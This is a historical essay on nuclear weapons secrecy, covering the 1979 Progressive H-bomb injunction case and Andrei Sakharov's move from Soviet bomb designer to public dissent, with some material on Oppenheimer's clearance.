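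The board had promised witnesses that their testimony would be confidential, but the Commission then published the transcript with cuts. Wellerstein, who found the deleted passages, thinks some would have helped the public understand Oppenheimer's position. In one, Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Commission, estimated that pursuing the Super might have meant building 20 to 80 fewer plutonium bombs. The censor probably removed the numbers because readers could have used them to work out how much tritium was involved. For each gram of tritium a reactor makes, it produces about 80 fewer grams of plutonium, so at 6 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, Dean's range implied 1.5 to 6 kilograms of tritium.

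Other cuts hid how strongly Oppenheimer had argued for small atomic weapons to defend Europe. Wellerstein calls him "a different sort of hawk" and thinks losing his clearance helped turn him into a martyr for opponents of the arms race.

In December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance. She wrote that the Commission had followed a flawed process and broken its own regulations. She added that the evidence suggested its leaders had been less concerned with protecting secrets than with discrediting Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have kept his clearance.

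## The Progressive case: a court stops an article

Unlike the scientists who argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the freelance writer Howard Morland had no clearance and had not agreed to keep the bomb's secrets. But in March 1979 a federal judge, relying mainly on the Atomic Energy Act and its born-secret rule, stopped him and a small magazine from publishing what he had worked out about the bomb. The ban lasted six months, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on it.

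### An article about secrecy

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its managing editor, Samuel Day, had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He thought the mystique of the hydrogen bomb kept the public ignorant and let vested interests continue the arms race unchecked. In 1978 he and the editor, Erwin Knoll, asked Morland for an article on government secrecy.

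Morland, a former Air Force captain, had taken only a few science courses at university. DeVolpi and colleagues write that he spent six months reading, interviewing Department of Energy officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and studying the *Congressional Record*. He said he had used only unclassified sources. He wanted to show that anyone who looked could find what many people considered the ultimate secret, and that secrecy therefore mainly stopped Americans from discussing their own weapons. He believed this regardless of whether his description of the bomb was correct, but he admitted that the article's value depended on its accuracy.

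In February 1979 Day therefore sent the draft for checking to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago: Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford. None of them had worked on nuclear weapons. They found serious errors and a couple of ideas that were new to them but that a competent physicist could probably work out. They found none of the numbers a designer would need. They couldn't tell how closely the article matched a real weapon. They recommended extensive revision and thought Morland could make his case against secrecy with far less detail.

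Most of them expected publication to do no harm. But Stanford told Day by telephone that it might take some of the mystique out of the bomb and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique did not deter any government that had the industry and the desire to build a bomb.

Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article. When the editors refused, he passed the draft to the Department of Energy and told the editors. The editors then submitted their own final version. According to the findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), it reached the department on 27 February with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy.

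The department could hardly do this without revealing secrets itself. On 1 March its general counsel phoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, offered to help rewrite the secret parts, about a fifth of the text, so the magazine could print the rest. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order.

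The government sued on 8 March. The first judge disqualified himself, and on 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order. The next day, Secretary of Energy James Schlesinger telephoned editors at four newspapers, partly to keep them from printing the article. One editor asked whether he cared about the legal precedent or about the article, and Schlesinger said he cared about both and that "either would be sufficient."

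### Warren's reasoning

On 26 March Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which would have barred publication until a full trial. To grant it, he had to find that the government was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.

Warren first considered Section 2274(b), which applies to anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data with reason to expect harm. He held that these words include printing it in a magazine. Three days earlier, James Goodale, a lawyer and executive vice president of the New York Times Company, had argued the opposite in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), noting that the section never mentions publishing. The Espionage Act uses very similar language, and a judge had found in 1971 that Congress deliberately left publication out of that act.

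The government's lawyers argued that Congress made information secret at birth in 1946 so that nobody could release it before officials had time to assess it, and that exempting newspapers would defeat this purpose. They could also cite the Act's provision for injunctions, which the Espionage Act lacks. Goodale acknowledged this difference but answered that a court could enjoin only what the Act already prohibited.

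News organisations told the court that writers could not know what the Act covered, since even a description of Hiroshima's victims might still be Restricted Data. Warren found that the Act was not vague as applied to this case. That was reasonable, because officials had warned these defendants twice before the suit, but the finding did little to help writers who had received no warning.

The magazine's main factual defence was that Morland's information was already public. The government admitted that some of it was, but claimed that the article contained a core that nobody had published. It also argued that putting public facts together could create a secret. Goodale objected that every invention is a combination of known facts, so the theory would make any new idea about atomic weapons government property. He added that the government could also have stopped the publication of John Aristotle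 Phillips's Princeton thesis under its reading.

Warren accepted the government's view because combining facts takes skill. He cited G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life*. He also noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left an elementary idea about chain reactions out of an equation, and that for about a year no other physicist noticed. Both examples show that people can miss things they could have worked out. But Taylor's calculation also supports the defence, since he needed no secret documents to make it.

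Warren then had to distinguish the Pentagon Papers case. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. Warren saw three differences: the history described events three to twenty years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied.

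The first two differences are real. The third is weaker, because in 1971 the government relied on the Espionage Act at first but largely gave up on it after losing in the trial court. DeVolpi and colleagues also point out that the Vietnam history was a government document, whereas Morland had developed his information himself, a difference that favoured the magazine. If the government could not suppress its own leaked papers, it needed a better reason to suppress what a private person had deduced.

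Warren went further and held that the Constitution would have allowed an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. He applied Justice Potter Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. He also compared the article to wartime news of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could suppress.

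The danger he described falls short of that test. He thought the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of gifted scientists. But he thought it "could possibly" let a medium-sized country move faster by helping it avoid some approaches that don't work. The country would still have to decide to build the weapon, then develop, test and deploy it. Damage that depends on all of those steps may be irreparable, but it is hard to call it immediate or certain.

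The government answered that the lost time would itself be the damage. According to one of its affidavits, the countries with hydrogen bombs had needed two to nine years to develop them after their first fission explosion. If the article shortened that interval for another country, nobody could restore the lost years by suppressing it later. Warren agreed that time can matter a great deal, and gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which had come too late to affect the war much.

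### The weighing of errors

Warren probably decided the case by comparing the consequences of two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe rights that a later court could restore, while wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk" and reasoned that people cannot enjoy free speech unless they are alive.

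The weakness of this argument is that Warren considered how bad the disaster would be but hardly considered how likely it was. The expected harm of publishing is the size of the disaster multiplied by the amount that the article raises its probability. Warren had evidence about the size but only conflicting opinions about the change in probability. Any claim of a large enough catastrophe would pass his test, however remote its connection to publication. *The New York Times*, which had at first called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", complained after the ruling that Warren had yielded to the authority of distinguished government witnesses.

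A defender of the ruling could reply that a judge who cannot estimate a probability should not assume it is tiny, especially when the restraint is temporary. This is a fair defence of a short delay, but it weakens as the months pass, because a magazine that misses a public debate cannot take part in it later.

Warren also thought the magazine would lose little, because he found "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. In a later brief, the Justice Department wrote that such details were useful to bombmakers but would not help political debate. Morland disagreed, quoting Oppenheimer's remark that no responsible person offers an opinion where he believes somebody else knows the truth. Morland argued that if the government's experts merely seemed to have a monopoly on the facts, they would also have a monopoly on "responsible" opinion.

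DeVolpi had an example from his own work. In the late 1970s American energy policy rested partly on the claim that nobody could dilute plutonium so that it still worked as reactor fuel but was of little use in a bomb. The supporting data were classified. DeVolpi did his own calculations from public sources and concluded that the claim was wrong. Amory Lovins used similar sources to defend it in *Nature*. Read literally, the Act would have made DeVolpi's whole book Restricted Data, so he could not have challenged the policy.

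This is a good argument that independent scientists sometimes need technical facts. It supports Morland less well, because his article was about secrecy and the arms industry, and his Argonne reviewers had told him that many of his details weren't relevant to his case.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren gave both sides a last chance to avoid it. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the magazine to accept some deletions and suggested settling out of court. Warren offered a panel of five mediators with clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the news media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. His plea failed, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

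### The scientists' affidavits

At this stage of a case, a judge usually relies on affidavits, which are written statements made under oath. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a selection of the case's affidavits that the magazine printed in May 1979, shows that qualified people disagreed sharply.

Three cabinet secretaries supported the government. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote that he was not a scientist and could not judge the article's technical importance, but that he understood from other officials that it would help countries develop the bomb. The heads of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, also gave statements. Roger Batzel of Livermore wrote that he personally reviewed the public literature on these weapons. Jack Rosengren, a nuclear physicist at a private research company, said Morland had gone "far beyond any other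 publication" in identifying the type of design the United States used.

The government's best-known witness was Hans Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and seen the Atomic Energy Commission censor his article about it. In his affidavit, he wrote that Morland's text had several technical errors but correctly described the bomb's essential design and operation. He did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew these ideas. Warren called the affidavit "impressive". Postol, for the defence, used Bethe's 1950 article as one of his sources.

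Postol filed two affidavits for the magazine to show that certain concepts were already in print. He and other defence physicists relied heavily on a diagram by Edward Teller in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. According to one affidavit, a physicist could arrive at Morland's ideas "not within years, but within hours". Two Livermore physicists, Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, also testified for the magazine. Kidder, who had once had extensive responsibility for designing these weapons, called Rosengren's statement misleading and partly false. Another Livermore physicist, Ralph Hager, advised against publication.

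Marsh, Stanford and DeVolpi gave a joint affidavit for the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted the court to appoint an independent panel of experts. They thought such a panel might well find that competent scientists could reach similar conclusions from public sources. Warren decided that a panel would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts", although his mediation plan would also have used weapons scientists.

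Neither experts with clearances nor experts without them could easily settle the question. A physicist who already knows the secret may see it in a vague diagram from which an outsider would learn nothing, or may fail to notice how easily an outsider could deduce it. One affidavit for the magazine made the second point about government reviewers. An outsider can say what is in the literature but cannot know which of many possible designs is right. The Argonne physicists had faced this problem when they first read the draft.

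Five university physicists signed affidavits saying that the basic ideas were widely known, although none of them was legally free to read Morland's article. The Justice Department had denied clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused clearances on principle. The government had one defence affidavit, and much of a second by Kidder, placed in the court's secret file. The public could read that Kidder thought Rosengren was wrong, but not all of Kidder's reasons.

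### Bethe and Kidder write to each other

Kidder believed that Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the evidence, and proposed that they argue it out by letter. *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains the ten letters they exchanged between April and the summer of 1979. Three were classified as secret. Bethe's university, Cornell, had no facility for secret mail, so he had to read and send such letters while visiting government sites around the country.

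Kidder's evidence began with a 1976 talk in which a Soviet physicist openly discussed an idea the United States kept secret. Magazines reported the talk, while officials in Washington telephoned American laboratories and asked them to keep quiet about it. Researchers in Japan and Germany understood the idea, and in 1977 a German scientist described it to Kidder, adding that he knew it was classified in America. Kidder told him he could not comment. Livermore's classification officer reported the conversation to Washington and questioned whether continued silence was wise.

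Bethe replied that each article revealed little, and that a foreigner would have to be very astute to put them together. He thought the most creative scientists did not read much, least of all "semi-scientific" magazines. He wrote that France had needed ten years to get from its first atomic bombs to a hydrogen bomb, despite having excellent physicists. (The gap was about eight years, counting from France's first atomic test in 1960.) He was not worried about West Germany or Japan, which had decided against nuclear weapons. He feared that countries such as South Africa and Argentina had competent scientists who might not find the main idea alone, and that Morland was serving it to them "on a platter".

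Kidder answered that a government serious about the hydrogen bomb would assemble a capable team and search the literature systematically. He saw no chance that such a team would miss the articles or fail to understand them together. The U.S. government could not claim that the secret was vital and also assume that other countries would search for it incompetently. He thought Morland's article would matter much less to their decision whether to build the bomb than the need for an unpredictable number of nuclear tests, at least one of them large, which might bring sanctions or even military action.

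Bethe conceded some of this. He agreed that their dispute depended on whether one read the articles separately or together, and that the lawsuit itself had drawn attention to the bomb. But he asked whether the government should let anyone publish a major military secret for fear of publicising it. He regarded the earlier disclosures as "a slow leak" and Morland's article as "a blow-out", and wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence for as long as feasible. He wrote that the two of them might have found some middle ground without the lawsuit.

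In July Kidder argued in a last secret letter that the *Encyclopedia Americana* diagrams showed something the government's own guide classified, that one magazine report directed readers to the Soviet physicist's paper, and that the French delay might have had other causes. Bethe wrote back by hand that he still disagreed about the French, but that on the two publications "you are right".

In this note, Bethe accepted that one publication contained classified information and that another pointed to it. He did not say that a foreign government would have combined them, or that the magazine should be free to publish. Morland reports that Kidder takes the note as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but it supports a narrower reading. Even so, it was an important concession from the witness whose affidavit had impressed the judge, and the court never saw it. Kidder did not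 tell Morland about the letters until 1999, and the government declassified the secret ones in 2001.

### A letter to a senator

The government's public affidavits created a security problem. Without them, readers of Morland's article would have had only a freelance writer's guess, but Rosengren and other government witnesses stated publicly that he had the basic principles right. Postol was so alarmed by Rosengren's statement that, according to Kidder, he got John Griffin, the Department of Energy's director of classification, out of bed at midnight to warn him.

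The four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They described the affidavits as an apparent breach of security and said the government might have confirmed Morland's information on purpose. Glenn's staff waited five or six weeks before asking the department for comments, and the department responded by classifying the letter.

A student newspaper at Berkeley, the *Daily Californian*, then printed the letter, defying a government order. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* counts seven newspapers that published it. The physicists had taken their concern about secrecy to a member of Congress, as critics of leaks usually recommend, but the government classified their letter too. The public learned of their complaint because journalists defied the government and published it.

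The four did, however, praise the department and Argonne for letting them speak and for helping two of them get the clearances they needed to assist the defence.

### Documents on a library shelf

The magazine's lawyers soon had better evidence than encyclopedias. For several years, anyone could have read two official weapons reports, one from 1956, in the public section of the Los Alamos library because the government had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report disclosed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Officials removed both reports from the shelves when they discovered the error.

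The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He heard arguments in a closed hearing on 12 June and refused three days later. Warren relied on an earlier ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, and held that a clerical error did not qualify. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports. He also dismissed recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine as too speculative. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, officials classified this opinion and would not let the defendants read it.

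The earlier ruling came from a dispute over a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had promised to keep the agency's secrets. Morland had made no such promise. The ruling rested on the sensible point that readers trust an official more than a rumour, but the two reports were the government's own documents and were more authoritative than anything Morland could write.

Warren also gave a narrower basis for his March order, saying that two of the three ideas had possibly been public already and that he had granted the injunction because of the third. The third had since turned out to be in the reports on an open shelf too. The injunction protected nothing if a foreign government had read those reports, but it might still have been useful if none had. Warren admitted that he couldn't tell which was true.

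### The government withdraws

The Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court both refused the magazine's request to speed up the appeal. Three appeal judges heard the case in Chicago in mid-September. By then the government had moved away from the Pentagon Papers test and was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune*, a mainstream newspaper, found this argument especially disturbing at a time when so many public dangers involved technical disputes.

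The *Progressive* case ended because of Charles Hansen, a hobbyist and 32-year-old computer programmer in California. He had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy, and the first one it classified would win. Worried about the case, he wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy that set out his own design. He had not seen Morland's description. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed real secrets.

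The department classified Hansen's letter and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government that it would print parts of the letter and dared it to go to court. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a small newspaper in Madison, published the letter first. The government withdrew its suit the next day, saying that the letter's publication had made the secret public. The Court of Appeals vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

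Within days, newspapers reported that officials had opened a criminal inquiry into whether government scientists, allegedly including some from Argonne, had leaked secrets. One source claimed that Hansen's letter resembled sections of the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who by then had the clearances to compare them, found no significant similarities. They faced possible prosecution for a year, until the Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would prosecute nobody. The four physicists later gave the University of Chicago Libraries a copy of the unclassified part of the closed-court file.

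### What the case left undecided

Because the government withdrew before the appeal judges ruled, no higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows the born-secret rule to cover a private person's ideas, whether "communicates" includes publishing, or whether technical information has less protection than other speech. Warren's opinion was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, no other court has to follow it, and the injunction it supported no longer exists. Lawyers can still cite it for its reasoning, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia overstates its force by saying that it still provides a precedent.

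Both sides had reason to be relieved. Goodale had warned in March that, with the courts growing more conservative, the magazine might do better not to press for a final decision. The government avoided a court decision against the rule, and DeVolpi and colleagues thought Hansen's letter had let it withdraw with its interpretation of the Act intact. But the columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that a prior restraint had been in force for six months and that other administrations could use it as an example.

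The department was more cautious in at least one later dispute. Its reviewers asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to a book about his work on the hydrogen bomb. But they did not try to block publication or force him to make the changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*. *The New York Times* reported the dispute, and the book rose to the top of Amazon's list for nuclear physics.

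## Sakharov: from secret laboratory to public dissent

Unlike *The Progressive*, which could argue its case in court and eventually print its article, Soviet weapons scientists had no independent courts or press to turn to. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked at a secret laboratory for 18 years and repeatedly tried to change weapons policy through official channels. In 1968 he appealed to the public in an essay that revealed no secrets, and lost his access to secret work because of it.

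The main events are undisputed, but most of the conversations are known from Sakharov's memoirs. Wellerstein (2014) quotes the memoirs at length in *Sakharov's turning point*. Edward Geist, who had examined the Soviet project's published documents, commented there that the memoirs are not always reliable.

### The Installation

In June 1948 the authorities assigned Sakharov, a 27-year-old junior researcher, to a group studying a possible hydrogen bomb. He had already turned down weapons work twice, but this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent", he recalls in sakharov.space's online biography, *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*. Within months he proposed the "layer cake", an atomic bomb surrounded by alternating shells of fusion fuel and uranium.

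In March 1950 Sakharov moved to the weapons laboratory at Sarov, an old monastery town about 500 kilometres from Moscow that the physicists called "the Installation". Barbed wire surrounded it, and it did not appear on maps. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, even its name stayed secret for some forty years. Prisoners had built the laboratory and its housing, and until 1953 he saw columns of them pass his windows every morning, followed by guard dogs.

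The state rewarded its leading weapons scientists generously. Sakharov had a very high salary by Soviet standards, and his family lived in half of a comfortable cottage. After the first test of his design, in August 1953, the government gave him a large cash prize, a car and a country house. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32 and eventually received the title Hero of Socialist Labour three times, each time by secret decree.

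In return he had to accept anonymity and isolation. By 1955 two armed officers of the KGB, the security police, lived next door. They were officially his "secretaries", but they protected him and were supposed "to prevent undesirable contacts". The government would not let him attend the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had discussed nuclear dangers since 1957. He could not tell his father, also a physicist, about his military work or his efforts to stop nuclear tests. In Physics Today's *Special Issue* (1990), an American recalls that when one of the visitors at a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk asked after Sakharov, their host answered, "Don't ask about him or you may be visited by the KGB."

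Inside the fence, however, Sakharov knew much more about his project than most Manhattan Project scientists had known about theirs. The physicists talked about politics quite freely and could read Western journals, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Sakharov also knew how the military would deliver his weapons. In 1953 the government used one of his reports to set the weight of a future warhead and therefore the size of its missile, which later launched the first satellite. He could also speak to the country's leaders in person, which Szilard never managed with Roosevelt or Truman.

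Sakharov did not yet object to the work itself. He found it horrible, but he thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war and believed that a balance of nuclear forces would prevent a real war.

### A toast and an answer

On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a new type of hydrogen bomb that designers could make almost as powerful as they liked. It exploded with the force of 1.6 million tons of TNT. The air was warmer higher up than near the ground, which bent the shock wave back towards the earth and made it stronger than the physicists had predicted. A trench collapsed and killed a young soldier, and a falling roof killed a two-year-old girl. Sakharov did not hold himself personally responsible for the deaths, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity".

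At dinner that evening, Sakharov gave the first toast, hoping that their devices would always explode as successfully as that day's, "but always over test sites and never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, replied with a joke about an old man who prays to God to harden him and guide him. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, because she can do the guiding herself.

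Sakharov understood this to mean that scientists would make the weapon but that "its use would lie entirely outside our control". He wrote that he had known this already, but that feeling it was different and "completely altered" his thinking. He still continued to design bombs for more than a decade.

### The 1958 estimate

Sakharov began to worry about the people the tests would harm. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, suggested that Sakharov write two articles on the dangers of fallout, one for scientists and one for general readers.

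The scientific article, *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, appeared in the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy* that June. Edward Teller and others in America were promoting "clean" hydrogen bombs, which would produce almost no fallout from fission. Sakharov answered that any nuclear explosion releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters all living tissue. Carbon-14 takes more than 5,000 years to decay by half.

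To estimate the dose, he used the carbon-14 that cosmic rays produce naturally. Scientists had measured both how fast it forms and how radioactive it makes living matter. If the carbon from bombs spread in the same way, a one-megaton explosion would eventually expose each person to 0.00075 roentgen, a very small dose. He assumed that the harm is proportional to the dose, however small, and that the world would have 30 billion people for most of the period. He put the risk of serious hereditary disease at one case per 10,000 roentgens, then tripled it to allow for cancer and other effects:

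0.00075 roentgen × 30,000,000,000 people × 0.0003 cases per roentgen ≈ 6,600 cases per megaton

The exact product is 6,750, but Sakharov rounded down during his calculation. These cases would occur over about 8,000 years. Radioactive strontium and caesium would raise the total to about 10,000 per megaton, so the 50 megatons he thought countries had already tested would harm about 500,000 people. His figure includes people with serious illnesses as well as deaths, though popular accounts often call them all deaths.

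Sakharov's estimate has held up fairly well. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, scaled the carbon-14 figure up to the 440 megatons exploded in the atmosphere by 1980 and got about 3 million serious cases. Modern estimates of dose and risk give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov overestimated the future population and underestimated the cancer risk, and the two errors roughly cancel out. Both calculations depend on the assumption that tiny doses do proportionate harm. Nobody can check the result by counting cases, because the extra cancers are too few to detect among those with other causes.

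Nobody could prove that radiation from nuclear tests had caused any particular death. Sakharov thought this made the tests morally worse because, he wrote, "the crime cannot be punished".

The article also shows how he could use his expertise without revealing his secret work. He had to discuss the fusion reactions in a bomb fuelled with lithium-6, but he wrote as an outsider might, describing this bomb as the type that "would seem" to be receiving the most attention. His data on cosmic rays and radiation damage came largely from published research, and he gave no details of how to build a bomb.

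Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's popular article, which appeared in a magazine for foreign readers and was not available to Soviet ones. The article supported Khrushchev's campaign against American testing, so its publication is weak evidence that Soviet scientists could criticise policy. Secrecy also limited its effect, because Sakharov was unknown outside the weapons programme and readers could not tell that he had designed the bombs he was warning them about. Von Hippel found no public notice of the scientific article in the West, although the US government was having the journal translated.

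### Khrushchev and the duplicate test

The Soviet halt lasted about six months. When the United States and Britain continued testing, Khrushchev ordered preparations to resume. Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to tell Khrushchev that computers and limited experiments could replace many of the tests, but Khrushchev refused. Later that year all three countries stopped testing.

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of nuclear scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. He had not asked for their opinion. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons, and asking whether the tests would do lasting harm to the test-ban negotiations and to disarmament.

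Khrushchev answered at dinner, speaking for half an hour or more in front of the other guests. He said Sakharov had "moved beyond science into politics" and should leave politics to the specialists. He added that the country had to negotiate from strength, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

Unlike Szilard's 1945 petition, which never got past the War Department, Sakharov's note reached Khrushchev at once, but it changed nothing. Khrushchev disagreed with Sakharov's argument and also rejected his right to make it, much as Oppenheimer had told Teller that scientists had no right to apply political pressure.

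Sakharov then helped build the largest bomb anyone has ever exploded. At full power it could have exceeded 100 megatons, but he decided to halve its power to reduce the harm. It exploded on 30 October 1961 with a yield of more than 50 megatons. Most of its energy came from fusion, so it left little ordinary fallout for its size. But by his own method of estimating harm, the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would harm about 330,000 people. The government gave him his third Hero medal for this work.

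In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a single test. A second weapons laboratory, separate from the Installation, had designed a warhead almost identical to his own laboratory's, and he thought testing both would double the number of victims for no military benefit. After failing to persuade Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, he offered to give up his own laboratory's test.

The rival warhead exploded on 25 September. It was as powerful as the designers had calculated but somewhat heavier than Sakharov's, so the officials went ahead with his as well. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to try to stop the second test, without success. Slavsky secretly made the test several hours earlier so that Sakharov could not interfere. It took place on 27 September, and Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept.

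Slavsky may have had a reason to test both warheads, since the lighter one was better for missiles and only a test could confirm that it worked. But by then Sakharov, unlike his colleagues, regarded atmospheric testing as a crime, comparable to secretly putting disease-producing microbes "into a city's water supply".

Sakharov had one success through official channels. The Soviet leadership accepted a proposal he had supported for the 1963 treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. By then, the Cuban missile crisis had made both sides more willing to reach an agreement.

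### The article that officials would not print

In the mid-1960s Sakharov made contacts outside the weapons programme. In 1964 he spoke at the Academy of Sciences against electing Nikolai Nuzhdin, a biologist who had helped destroy Soviet genetics under Stalin. The members rejected Nuzhdin by 114 votes out of 137. The speech made Sakharov known among biologists, and through them he met Zhores Medvedev. Medvedev's banned history of the destruction of Soviet genetics was the first samizdat Sakharov read. Samizdat was writing that people typed and passed from hand to hand to avoid the censors.

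In 1967 Sakharov wrote to the new leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in defence of imprisoned dissidents. Slavsky called him a good scientist but a muddleheaded politician, according to extracts from Sakharov's memoirs in Time's *Sakharov*. Officials demoted Sakharov and cut his pay by nearly half.

In July of that year Sakharov sent the government a nine-page secret letter on missile defence, with two technical appendices. The United States had proposed that both countries hold off building systems to shoot down incoming missiles. He argued that accepting would benefit the Soviet Union, because a race to build such defences would make nuclear war much more likely.

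Sakharov enclosed a ten-page article with the letter and asked permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper. He thought it would help "American scientists to curb their hawks". He had separated the public argument from the technical appendices and was writing as a loyal adviser, but officials still refused. In 1958 they had let him write about the dangers of nuclear weapons when it suited Khrushchev's policy. This time the government had not adopted the policy he recommended, and he was not allowed to seek public support for it.

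### *Reflections* goes abroad

Early in 1968 Sakharov began a much longer essay, "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom", which he wrote at the Installation between seven in the evening and midnight. He made no attempt to hide it. A secretary there retyped the manuscript and automatically gave the KGB a copy.

According to the American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, Sakharov began his 1968 essay with the danger that missile defences would lead to nuclear war, a subject on which he was a leading expert. He then discussed famine, pollution, Stalin's crimes and the need for the socialist and capitalist systems to move towards each other. In the opening paragraphs, he wrote that people need the "freedom to obtain and distribute information" and to debate without fear, and that only freedom of thought could protect them from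 the myths that lead to dictatorship (Sakharov, 1968).

Sakharov based his political argument on things any informed reader could discuss, not on secret information. He wrote about how destructive thermonuclear missiles were, how cheap they were and how hard they were to stop, but he did not explain how to build one. His secret work had convinced him of the danger and gave his warning authority. He was just as cautious later, and wrote very little in his memoirs about events connected with his classified work.

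On 1 April Sakharov took a typed copy to Moscow and gave it to the historian Roy Medvedev, Zhores's brother, who showed it to friends. After Sakharov made a few changes, Medvedev arranged for a dozen or more carbon copies. Medvedev warned that some might end up abroad, and Sakharov replied that he had taken this into account. Sakharov recalls in Time that they wrote their messages down in case the KGB was listening.

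On 18 May Sakharov told Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, that he was giving the essay to samizdat. "For God's sake, don't do that," Khariton said. In June the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, asked Khariton to get Sakharov to withdraw it. Khariton read the essay and called it awful, but Sakharov answered that it reflected his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw it. Sakharov also sent a copy to Brezhnev.

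In mid-June the dissident writer Andrei Amalrik passed a copy to a Dutch correspondent, and the Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* published the first part on 6 July. Sakharov heard the news on a foreign radio station on 10 July. The next morning he told Khariton and left for Moscow. He never entered his office again. *The New York Times* printed the full text on 22 July. Publishers estimated that more than 18 million copies appeared worldwide in 1968 and 1969.

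Slavsky summoned Sakharov at the end of July. According to the extract in Time, Slavsky objected to the essay's politics and complained that Sakharov had criticised the leaders' privileges while enjoying the same ones. He also said that if the West used nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would retaliate at once with everything it had. Alarmed, Sakharov answered that people were making life-and-death decisions without any check from public debate. A couple of weeks later Khariton told him to stay in Moscow "for the time being", which Sakharov understood as dismissal.

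In Sakharov's account, neither Slavsky nor Khariton accused him of revealing a secret. The KGB classified his activity as "politically harmful", according to sakharov.space. The government removed him from secret work because of his opinions. After that, like Oppenheimer after 1954, he could no longer see the information he needed to advise on weapons.

### A prisoner of old secrets

Officials began to invoke secrecy against Sakharov once he was speaking regularly to foreign journalists. In August 1973 Mikhail Malyarov, the deputy chief prosecutor, summoned him for a warning. The Chronicle of Current Events' *About Sakharov, Dec ’73 (30.11)* (2016), a republished samizdat bulletin, reports Malyarov's claim that Sakharov was giving foreigners information useful to their intelligence services. Sakharov denied it. He writes in Time that he responded by inviting some 30 Western correspondents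 to his flat on 21 August. A week later newspapers printed a letter from 40 members of the Academy denouncing him.

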